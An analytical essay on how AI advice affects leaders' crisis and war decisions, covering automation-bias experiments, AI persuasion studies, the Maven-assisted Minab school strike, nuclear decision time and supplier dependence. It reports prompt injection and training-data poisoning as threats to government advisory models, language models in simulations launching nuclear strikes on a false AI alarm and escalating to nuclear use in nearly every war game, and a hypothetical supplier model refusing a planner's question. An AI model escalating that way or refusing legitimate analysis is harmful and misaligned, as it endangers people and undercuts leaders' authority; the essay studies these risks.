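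Both kinds of adviser can be deceived. CIA officials came to think that Curveball had lied to win asylum. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who teaches at Harvard, predicts in the Harvard Gazette's *Worried about how AI may affect foreign policy?* that any system that makes recommendations to a government "will be hacked". He says Russia is already manipulating training data. An enemy without access to the model could also hide instructions in a document that the model will read, a technique called prompt injection.

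Schneier is making a prediction, and he gives no example of a government's AI adviser that someone has already corrupted. But his worry is reasonable, because tampering with a model could do wider damage than a lying source. Curveball could damage only the analysis that used his reports, and the agencies could recall those reports once they knew. Someone who alters a model's training could affect its answers on any subject, and no one could list the papers that need correcting. Staff have a better chance of tracing the effects of a planted document, provided that the system records what it read. The difference in how far the damage spreads is one of degree, but the difference in whether anyone can undo it is close to one of kind. Schneier wants governments to run their own models for sensitive work, which would reduce their dependence on suppliers but would not keep out a hostile intelligence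 service.

### What matters with one hour left

A president with an hour to decide cannot establish a model's track record, find out whether someone has tampered with it, or settle who will answer for its mistakes. Her government has to do those things beforehand. If it hasn't, she should give the model's judgments less weight, however precise they look.

A leader can still find out what an assessment depends on. For a factual claim, such as what a ship is carrying, she can ask which two or three documents support it and send someone to read the originals. This check exposed the false report about the Chinese ship, and good software would make it quicker than it was in 2002. She can also ask whether the Pentagon and the CIA reached the same conclusion with the same model. If she has staff who know the system and a supplier that lets them run it again, they can remove the key document or swap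 the countries' names and see what changes. The whole exercise might take 20 minutes.

AI forecasts that draw on thousands of documents are harder to check than the Iraq estimate was, because removing any single document may change nothing. The lack of a human witness matters most in these cases. Powell had several days, could question the CIA's director, and sincerely wanted to remove weak claims, but he never spoke to Henoch. An hour with her would probably have been enough. If a model's assessment of a rival contains an unnoticed error, there may be nobody like her to find, especially as fewer officials follow the subject without the software.

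## Do decision-makers defer to machine advice?

An official who could trace an error in an AI assessment still has to suspect that there is one. People who accept machine advice too readily won't ask for the documents behind it, and people who distrust it will discard warnings that were right. American forces have done both. In 2003, the tracking and identification software of Patriot missile systems failed in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, put part of the blame on the established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian, according to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*

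Accidents like these can't show how often people make each mistake. Experiments can, at least for the people who take part in them.

### Identifying aircraft with an adviser

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's forces or to an adversary's. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave them advice that was randomly right or wrong. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Respondents could then keep or change their answer.

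Respondents with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 per cent for people who knew a little and fell to 16 per cent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and the well informed are more balanced. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for people who got none right.

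These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they look. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer as reliance, whether the advice was right or wrong, so some people at the peak of the curve may have been correcting their mistakes. The far end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

### West Point cadets

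Kahn and colleagues fixed the first problem when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They counted right and wrong advice separately and used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the answer against a guide. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

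| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Switched to wrong AI advice, estimated share of rounds in which it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer although the AI was right, share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, and the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They think military training probably helped. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the public responded almost equally to both. Cadets also tended to disagree that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public tended to agree.

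Kahn and colleagues accept that the study can't show that training caused any of this. The cadets were all at an American academy and answered in 2025, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022. The cadets were also much better at the task, since the public's 52 per cent is close to guessing between two answers. Once the analysis took account of who was a cadet, knowledge and experience of AI no longer predicted who would follow wrong advice. This fits poorly with the earlier curve, in which background in AI was the main explanation.

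Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. The figure is probably much too high. Each cadet played five easier rounds, with about a four-in-nine chance of getting AI advice in each, so 236 cadets should have had about 520 easier rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they seem to have included rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who answered correctly and kept that answer after the AI confirmed it would then count as having rejected the advice. Otherwise, cadets must have refused correct advice about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe.

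This problem affects the automation bias figures less, because only people who started with the right answer could switch to wrong advice. If anything, the comparison may be unfair to the cadets, who probably started with the right answer more often and so had more chances to be misled. But the experiment doesn't show how often either group ignored good advice.

### A false alarm in a simulated nuclear crisis

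Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more mistakes by following automation when it was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better systems may therefore not solve the problem. An undergraduate thesis, which no journal has reviewed, describes an experiment on the same effect in a situation much closer to a president's. The student modelled it on the night in 1983 when Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged a computer's warning of American missiles to be false.

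In the experiment, 113 people worked through five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each one, they had a minute and 45 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the chance that North Korea would launch, and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four, they learned what North Korea had done. One group had only the indicators. Two other groups also received risk estimates from what they believed was an AI system. In the first four crises, one of these groups received only reasonable estimates, while the other received one plainly unreasonable alarm. In the fifth crisis, the indicators looked calm, but the supposed AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a strike.

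Of the people whose AI system had always been reliable, 31.4 per cent launched, compared with 8.8 per cent of those with no AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen the system fail. Those percentages fit groups of 35, 34 and 44 people, which would mean that 11, 3 and 4 people launched. Most participants had no relevant expertise, and pressing a button in a survey is very different from starting a war.

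No group received the same advice from a human analyst, so the experiment can't separate deference to machines from deference to any adviser who has been right four times in a row. The effect of seeing one failure is the more useful finding, because armed forces could stage failures in training. But the last crisis tested only how people responded to an alarm that the evidence didn't support. People who have seen one false alarm might also ignore a true one, as the crew of the Vincennes ignored a correct identification.

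The student also put the same crises to two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable system, GPT-3.5 launched in nine of ten runs and GPT-4 in four. Both models are now old and ten runs is a small sample, but an agency that plans to have one model check another's draft would want to know whether its own models behave this way.

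### What senior officers say they trust

Older and more senior officers may be harder to sway. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the United States draws its generals and admirals, in October 2023, when far fewer soldiers had chatbots at work. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI technology that the Army might adopt in a large war against an equal opponent, and rated their trust in each on a five-point scale. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including purpose, accuracy, human oversight and civilian deaths.

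On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most accurate systems and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine acted alone. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust to 0.47. International regulation raised it by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but added that it was a big part of the future.

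Lushenko thinks his results contradict claims that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. They do show that senior officers have discriminating opinions. But he measured trust, not reliance, and no officer in the survey had to make a decision after reading an AI assessment. He presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, arguing that the same attitudes would carry over, but its descriptions concern Army equipment on the battlefield. He also acknowledges that a survey can't reproduce the fatigue and anxiety of a crisis.

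His most telling result for a head of government may be that officers trusted AI most for collecting intelligence, at 0.68, and significantly less for carrying out strikes. In the false report about the Chinese ship, the machine's error was in the intelligence.

### Arguing with a machine

The advisers in these experiments gave only an answer or an estimate, but a chatbot can also argue for its advice. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compares the persuasiveness of AI with that of people who persuade professionally or in competition. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, ran four experiments with 6,923 listeners.

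In one experiment, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation lasting about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether they were talking to a person. Some talked to elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the issues and had three weeks' notice. The debaters moved listeners 8.3 points further than a chat on a neutral subject did, and AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a later experiment with real money, listeners could donate from a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised 21 pence more per listener than the neutral chat did, while professional canvassers raised 7 pence more.

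The debaters were still less persuasive than the AI after eight hours of practice with it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI was held to the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than they were, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. How far listeners moved was closely related to the number of claims, and less closely to the number of accurate claims. Listeners' feeling that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were false.

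Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to persuade by providing information. Nobody should tell a briefing system to persuade, but a leader does want information from a briefing. A president who asks a chatbot a question and gets back thirty-odd specific claims can check two or three of them. An ambassador who disagrees has to rebut them one at a time, from memory. The slowed-down AI suggests a simple precaution, capping the length of what the system may send a leader, though a cap would also leave out things she might want to know.

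Other features of the experiments make them a poor guide to how leaders respond to advice. Participants were online volunteers typing to strangers, while a prime minister hears her advisers in person and has usually known them for years. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's advantage may not hold against someone the listener already trusts. It was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew the subject better. The experiments covered opinions on British domestic policy rather than forecasts about an adversary, and they did not test whether a system can win a leader over by flattery.

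When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with listeners in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversations, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is reassuring about elections but much less so about a crisis, in which the leader acts on the same day.

### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), which cites The Washington Post. That averages about one every 86 seconds, although planners had presumably chosen many of the targets beforehand.

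Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates that day, according to the same account. It ranked targets by importance with the help of Anthropic's Claude, recommended weapons and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Kahn and colleagues cite Katrina Manson's March report for Bloomberg that commanders were getting information within minutes that used to take hours or days. They also cite an earlier comparison in which 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

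Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, said that humans kept the final say over what to hit and when. That may well be true of every strike, but a cell of 20 has far fewer people who might remember that a building changed hands, and each of them has far more targets to approve. None of these accounts includes how many of Maven's recommendations officers rejected.

### The school in Minab

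On the first day of the campaign, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, Military Times put the death toll at 168 or more, citing UN and Iranian officials. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 deaths and found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Bloomberg reported that 123 children died.

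The Minab school building once stood inside a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 a wall separated it from the compound, and by the time of the strike the school had its own website. At least one American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the analyst recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database continued to list the site as military.

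The Pentagon has investigated the strike but had not published its findings by 23 October 2026. Public knowledge of them comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg, as relayed in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The officials said some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on AI, particularly Maven, because they expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians, and the Trump administration's order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to settle the targets.

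Others dispute how much the software contributed. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it, and there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans were to blame, not AI, and David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Everyone quoted, including the unnamed officials, has some interest in where the blame falls.

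These accounts conflict less than they seem to. An officer who approves a strike because the software flagged no problem has made the decision but has also deferred to the software. Researchers call this an error of omission, a failure to act because the automation gave no alert. An error of commission is following wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues note that their experiment could detect only errors of commission, because respondents could revise their answers only after receiving advice. The cadets' good results therefore provide little reassurance about Minab.

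Since the strike, Palantir has built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These tools may well catch the next outdated entry, but they will also give officers a better reason to expect the software to catch it. If the officials' account is right, that expectation was the problem in February.

### Would a head of government defer more, or less?

All of this evidence comes from cadets, officers, operators and the public. No published study appears to have tested a president or prime minister. Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the public partly by arguing that identifying aircraft is a job for fairly junior personnel, who should perform much as anyone else would. That is reasonable for their experiment, but it gives no reason to think the results apply to someone deciding whether to go to war.

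There are good reasons to expect leaders to defer less. People who reach high office tend to be confident in their own judgment, and in the aircraft task, people who had done well in practice changed their answers less often. Earlier research also found that people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. A leader will also take the blame, and people usually blame harmful action more than harmful inaction. That should make her slow to strike on a machine's recommendation, though it might also make her quick to accept a machine's finding that nothing is wrong. Unlike a survey respondent with seven seconds to answer, she can usually have someone check the analysis.

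But leaders may lack the skill behind that confidence. The people who resisted advice in the aircraft task had just completed five practice rounds with feedback, and a president gets no such practice at judging whether a rival is bluffing. Respondents also relied on their advisers more when the task got harder. Many leaders have tried a chatbot without learning much about how it works. If Horowitz and Kahn's curve is right, that would put them near its top. A system that has served a government well for years would also have a longer record of success than the one in the nuclear simulation, which had been right only four times.

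Wariness of machines also protects a leader only if she knows that a machine wrote what she is reading, and the commanders in the case of the Chinese ship didn't know this.

Leaders will therefore probably defer less than the experiments suggest on whether to use force, and more than they suggest on what is happening. Confidence, high stakes and fear of blame all affect the decision to give the order, which the leader knows is hers. She has little skill in judging the facts and often doesn't know where the claims came from, and if she thinks as Lushenko's officers do, she trusts AI most for intelligence. Deferring on the facts can be enough to determine whether she gives the order. The officers who approved the strike on Minab could have refused it, but they had no reason to if they believed the building was a military base.

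## Short deadlines and faster rivals

An official who suspects that an AI assessment is wrong needs time to show it. Staff might take 20 minutes to rerun a model without its key document, which is possible only if the leader can wait that long. The decision window may be a few minutes or several weeks, so the same system can leave one leader in control and another with little choice but to agree.

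### Ten minutes after a missile warning

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. If the president wants to fire American land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them, an option called launch on warning, several steps have to fit into that half hour. The true timings of these steps are secret, so the table uses round figures broadly in line with public estimates.

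| Step | Minutes taken | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| Russian missiles take off | 0 | 30 |
| Satellites detect the launch and pass on the data | 2 | 28 |
| Officers judge whether the attack is real | 3 | 25 |
| Staff reach the president and her advisers and brief them | 5 | 20 |
| The order goes out and crews launch | 5 | 15 |
| American missiles get clear of the area | 5 | 10 |

That leaves ten minutes to decide. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive in 15 minutes. The other steps take that long even without the last one, so the president would have no time to decide.

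Ten minutes is too short for the checks that exposed the false report about the Chinese ship. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general who ran Project Maven in its early years, warns that in a real crisis nobody may have time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence. He wants governments to identify in advance every place where AI could influence a nuclear decision, including ordinary intelligence systems that have no formal link to nuclear weapons. He would also require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

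The ten-minute limit depends as much on which option the president chooses as on the missile's flight time. American submarines at sea would probably survive an attack, so she could wait until warheads landed and retaliate hours later. But by then she might be dead, and most of the land-based missiles would be gone. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that 30 specialists at a workshop observed that governments can create decision time in several ways, some of them less risky than AI. It recommends comparing AI with the alternatives, including changes in doctrine, before adopting it.

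### Cuba in 1962

John F. Kennedy had far longer to decide how to respond to Soviet missiles in Cuba. An American spy plane photographed the missile sites on 14 October 1962, and Kennedy learned of them two days later. He kept the discovery secret until 22 October, when he announced a naval blockade, and Nikita Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. The recorded meetings of Kennedy's advisory committee run to 43 hours (Payne, 2026, *AI Arms and Influence*), which is nearly 260 times as long as the ten-minute window.

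Kennedy used the time to change his mind. On the first day he expected to bomb the missile sites, but by the sixth he had settled on the blockade. Americans learned only decades later that Soviet forces on the island already had tactical nuclear warheads, which they might have used against an invasion. An AI system trained on what Washington knew that October would also have lacked this fact, so its faster assessment could have contained the same error.

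Long crises also contain short deadlines. On 27 October 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane over Cuba. Kennedy's advisers had already agreed to bomb the missile battery responsible if this happened, but he postponed the strike, and the crisis ended the next day. A leader can often postpone a deadline that her own side has set, unlike one set by an incoming warhead. The United States and Israel chose the date of their opening strikes on Iran in 2026, so they were partly responsible for the shortage of time to check targets.

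### Three false alarms

Officers have already had to decide within minutes whether to believe a machine's warning of nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado and at the Pentagon showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Officers at the headquarters checked the satellites and radars that fed the computers, found that none had detected a missile, and called off the alarm after about six minutes. The screens had shown a training scenario that someone had run on a computer connected to the live warning system.

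Robert Gates, who later headed the CIA, recounted that a call woke Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning with news of some 220 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to call Carter when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had reported the missiles. Gates dated this to 1979, but that year's November alarm came in daylight, so he may have been describing one of the false alarms that a faulty computer chip caused in June 1980.

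Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre on 26 September 1983 when the computer reported that the United States had launched five missiles. According to Chatham House, he doubted the report because he thought an American attack would begin with more than five missiles and knew the satellite system was new and little tested. Soviet ground radars had not confirmed the launches either. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles, and his superiors later reprimanded him for not following procedure.

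Some invented figures show why it mattered that Petrov's alarm reported only five missiles. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 10,000 and a false alarm on one night in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance of a real attack is one in 11, or about 9 per cent. Now suppose that only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while half of all false alarms show that few. The odds against a real attack rise from ten to one to 500 to one. Petrov didn't do this sum, but he doubted the alarm for the same reason. He inferred from the purpose of an attack that a real one was unlikely to begin with so few missiles. No warning system could have learned the one-in-100 figure from experience, because nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack.

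On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews tracked a rocket rising off the Norwegian coast on a path that resembled that of an American submarine missile. The rocket was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. The alarm reached Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Some specialists think that later accounts exaggerated the danger. No particular officer is known to have doubted the radar. It had correctly detected a rocket, but people misjudged what kind it was.

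AI could have helped in 1995, because software with access to the foreign ministry's mail could have matched the Norwegian notice to the radar track in seconds. The other two cases are less encouraging. In 1979, American officers could compare the computer's picture with the data from the sensors behind it. If an AI system merged all the sensor data into one assessment, officers would lose that comparison unless the system also displayed each sensor separately. A modern system might well have classified the report of five missiles as doubtful, as Petrov did, but an officer who saw only its conclusion couldn't tell whether the number had affected it.

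Pranay Vaddi, senior director for arms control on Joe Biden's National Security Council staff, thinks such stories give a misleading picture of today's risks. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 interview, he says that nuclear states have since built systems in which peace doesn't rest on one person's refusal, as it did with Petrov. That is reassuring about a lone officer's mistake, but less so if the several people who now share the decision are all reading the same AI assessment.

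### Can AI lengthen the window?

Vaddi also makes the best case that AI would give leaders more time. A president whose warning systems detect an attack sooner can spend the extra minutes deciding whether to strike back at once or ride out the attack. In the table, satellite data and human assessment take five minutes. If AI cut those five minutes to one, the president would have 14 minutes instead of ten. Chatham House argues that AI in early warning could also give leaders time to calm a crisis if it doesn't raise false alarms.

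The table also shows a limit on how much time AI can save. Software can't slow the missile down or make the president easier to reach, and even instant detection and assessment would leave her only 15 minutes. To gain more, a government would have to detect preparations for a launch instead of the launch itself. Satellites might show crews fuelling a missile hours before it flew, but the images couldn't show the crews' intentions, and they might be holding a drill. The president would have more time but weaker evidence. She would also have the new option of destroying the missile on the ground, but the strike would have to land before the launch.

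The wording and presentation of an AI warning could determine how a leader responds. The Federation of American Scientists compares a green box that reads "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one that announces launch preparations, though both could describe the same trucks. Participants in its workshop feared that a system meant to give leaders more time to decide might give them less, because AI analysis would encourage them to decide sooner and so speed up the conflict.

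Leaders can lose time to think even if the software works perfectly. Suppose AI saves a government's staff six hours in a crisis with a 24-hour deadline, giving the prime minister six more hours to think. If the rival government then expects a quicker reply and cuts its deadline to 12 hours, she has six hours less than she would have had without AI under the original deadline.

### A rival that decides faster

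Game theory can show when this kind of pressure is hard to resist. Suppose two states in a crisis each choose either to deliberate, with people checking the analysis, or to rely on AI speed and act on the AI's output. The table gives each state's result, with State A's first. Higher numbers are better.

| | State B deliberates | State B relies on speed |
|---|---|---|
| State A deliberates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
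| State A relies on speed | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If State B deliberates, State A gets 4 by being fast and only 3 by deliberating. If State B is fast, State A gets 2 by being fast and 1 by deliberating. State A therefore does better by being fast whatever State B does. The same is true for State B, so both rely on speed and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had deliberated. Fear of being slower than the other is enough to produce this result, even if neither leader trusts the software or wants it to decide.

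If being the only fast state yields 2.5 instead of 4, State A does better by deliberating when State B deliberates, since 3 is more than 2.5. Joint deliberation is then stable, because neither side gains by abandoning it. Joint speed is also stable, because a state that deliberates against a fast rival still gets only 1, while matching the rival's speed yields 2. State A therefore has to judge what State B will do. If p is the probability that State B deliberates, State A expects 1 + 2p from deliberating and 2 + 0.5p from speed, so deliberating is better only if p is above two-thirds.

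A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear decisions could raise p, but rivals can't easily check such promises. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments can count planes and missiles but not AI, so rivals may disagree about who is ahead. They expect a race for better AI to speed up the automation of warfare and leave leaders less time in a crisis. They also think automating nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system designed to retaliate if the leadership had been killed.

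Real crises differ in how much a state gains by being the only side that moves fast. A ship under missile attack is close to the first version of the game, because waiting may get the crew killed. The Cuban missile crisis was closer to the second. Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev would have gained much by acting a day earlier, and both did better by waiting. The speed of the American strikes on Iran mostly shows the value of carrying out a decision quickly, though it may look like evidence for the first version. A state that can strike within an hour of an order has more time to think before giving it.

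Submarines reduce what the slower side loses. If a state that deliberates against a fast rival gets 2.25 instead of 1, while the gain from being the only fast one stays at 2.5, deliberating is better whatever the rival does. AI could undo this by making submarines easy to find. Vaddi doesn't think that is close to happening. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official interviewed with him by ChinaTalk, thinks governments can't count on hiding such large vessels even for the next five to ten years.

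Most crises between nuclear powers therefore probably resemble the second version of the game, at least while their submarines remain hard to find. But leaders will act on the version they believe they are in. Rendall and colleagues note that fear of a first strike could make a state quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear was unjustified.

### When AI slows a decision

AI can also make decisions slower, although the game treats relying on it as the fast choice. *How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a Carnegie Endowment exercise in which technology and regional experts worked through an imaginary Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The organisers offered them a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military moves and explain the likely consequences. The experts immediately wanted to know more about the system, because they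 wouldn't act on its recommendations without understanding the reasons for them. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room, so the assistant gave them more to consider.

The exercise included a fake video of Chinese forces arresting Taiwan's president. Officials would need time to find out whether it was real, and by then the public and Congress might already be demanding a harder response. The experts also had trouble interpreting China's moves when intelligence suggested an AI system was making them. An aggressive manoeuvre might have been a deliberate choice, an intended feature of the system or a malfunction. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment in which people were more willing to retaliate when a rival's AI-enabled weapon killed Americans by accident than when the accident involved only a human operator.

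A leader who questions the AI's analysis keeps more control than one who accepts the first answer, but she may lose the initiative. Doubt slowed the experts because they knew they were dealing with an AI system and had time to question it. A blockade lasts for weeks, and workshop participants face no real deadline. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship had no such doubts because they didn't know that a chatbot had produced the report.

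Chivvis and Kavanagh also warn that time pressure could have the opposite effect. If a group is very confident in the system, members may converge on its view and stop listening to experienced colleagues who disagree. One participant compared having an AI at a National Security Council meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh think the outcome would depend heavily on how much the officials had practiced with the system beforehand.

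### AI models playing national leaders

A deadline may change the choices of language models as well as people. Robert Peters cited Payne's King's College London study as a reason to keep launch decisions with people. In the study, three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, controlled two fictional nuclear powers modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games.

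In every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Neither side could see the other's current choice. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on cities. The models received a description of each action but not its score. To represent accidents, the program sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one and informed only the side whose action had changed.

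Nine games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in all but one of the games (95 per cent). In the exception, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear use. A model threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because an accident pushed GPT-5.2's choice up to that level. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession.

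Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2 and little on Claude and Gemini. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models and won six of eight with a deadline. On Payne's scale, where the first tactical nuclear strike scores 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000, its average action rose from 78 in open-ended games to 200 in games with a deadline. Claude's average rose only from 187 to 198, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180.

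Payne suggests that training had made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance, though he accepts that he can't prove this from outside the company. A simpler explanation is that a cautious player can wait while more turns remain but gains nothing by waiting on the last one. A human player might gamble then too, so the model's change in behavior doesn't show that it reasoned badly.

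Payne didn't test the same scenario with and without a deadline, so the deadline's effect is hard to isolate. The open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in world power, while in two of the four deadline scenarios the models faced destruction, and in one, whoever struck first would probably survive. Payne thinks the deadline explains the change because each model behaved consistently across scenarios, but each pairing played only a few games per scenario, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

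The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. Fighting wore down both armies, but the scoring didn't penalise civilian deaths. The models weren't shown the scores, but the results of earlier turns showed what had worked. The 95 per cent is therefore partly a result of how Payne designed the game.

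No people played the same game, so there is no human rate for comparison. Vaddi told ChinaTalk that nuclear use in war games depends on what the designers want to test, since a game about restoring peace after a nuclear strike has to include one. Payne cites a 2024 study that compared language models with national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. By his account, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded.

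We would learn little from even a perfect version of this tournament about how a model would advise a president. Payne's models played leaders trying to win, whereas a president would ask an adviser what the rival was likely to do or what could go wrong, and could then ask more questions. Two of the three models were also cheaper than the best their makers offered, and all three companies have since released newer models.

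The tournament does suggest a test for any system that might advise a leader. Staff can give it the same crisis scenario many times, with and without a deadline, and see whether the advice changes. If it does, they have to decide whether the deadline justifies the change or the model is reacting to urgent language. They need to do this before a crisis, because the ten minutes after a missile warning are too short.

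In one scenario, Payne told the models that intelligence agencies had high confidence that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack. Against Gemini, Claude began by ordering its forces back to their starting positions. Its stated reasons were that its intelligence on the opponent had significant gaps and that acting on a mistake could itself cause a nuclear war, which is similar to Petrov's reasoning. In another game with the same warning, Gemini launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn.

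## Dependence on the companies that supply the systems

In Payne's tournament, Claude and Gemini responded very differently to the same nuclear warning. A president who takes advice from such a model relies partly on choices made by unelected staff at the company that trained it, even though the company probably didn't set out to write nuclear policy.

Suppose a prime minister's foreign ministry rents a model from a foreign company. During a dispute with a neighbour, a planner asks the model how the neighbour would cope if its power grid failed. The model refuses to answer because the company has trained it not to discuss attacks on power stations, and the prime minister never hears of an option that she might have wanted to decide against for herself. Later the company updates the model to raise fewer false alarms, and it now estimates a 40 per cent chance of attack from reports that would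 previously have led it to estimate 60 per cent. Then the company falls out with the ministry and switches the service off.

Staff would notice at once if the supplier refused a request or shut the system down, but they might never notice an update to the model. An update could therefore do the most harm to the prime minister's real authority. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the supplier can make the adviser, here the model, less likely to favour what the leader would have chosen, and she would have no reason to stop approving its advice until something went wrong. Staff can guard against this by regularly asking the model the same questions and comparing the answers.

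### States that have to buy

In *Architectures of AI*, Hammond-Errey (2026) argues that most states have less freedom to decide on war because they depend on technology companies, or soon will, and that smaller states are the most exposed. She looks beyond the AI models to the data, computing power, connections, energy and skilled workers behind them, most of which a few companies control. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold an estimated 70 per cent of the global cloud computing market. By one count, Australia had less than 1 per cent of the world's computing capacity in 2022. In 2024 it announced an A$2 billion partnership with Amazon to build a cloud for its classified military and intelligence data.

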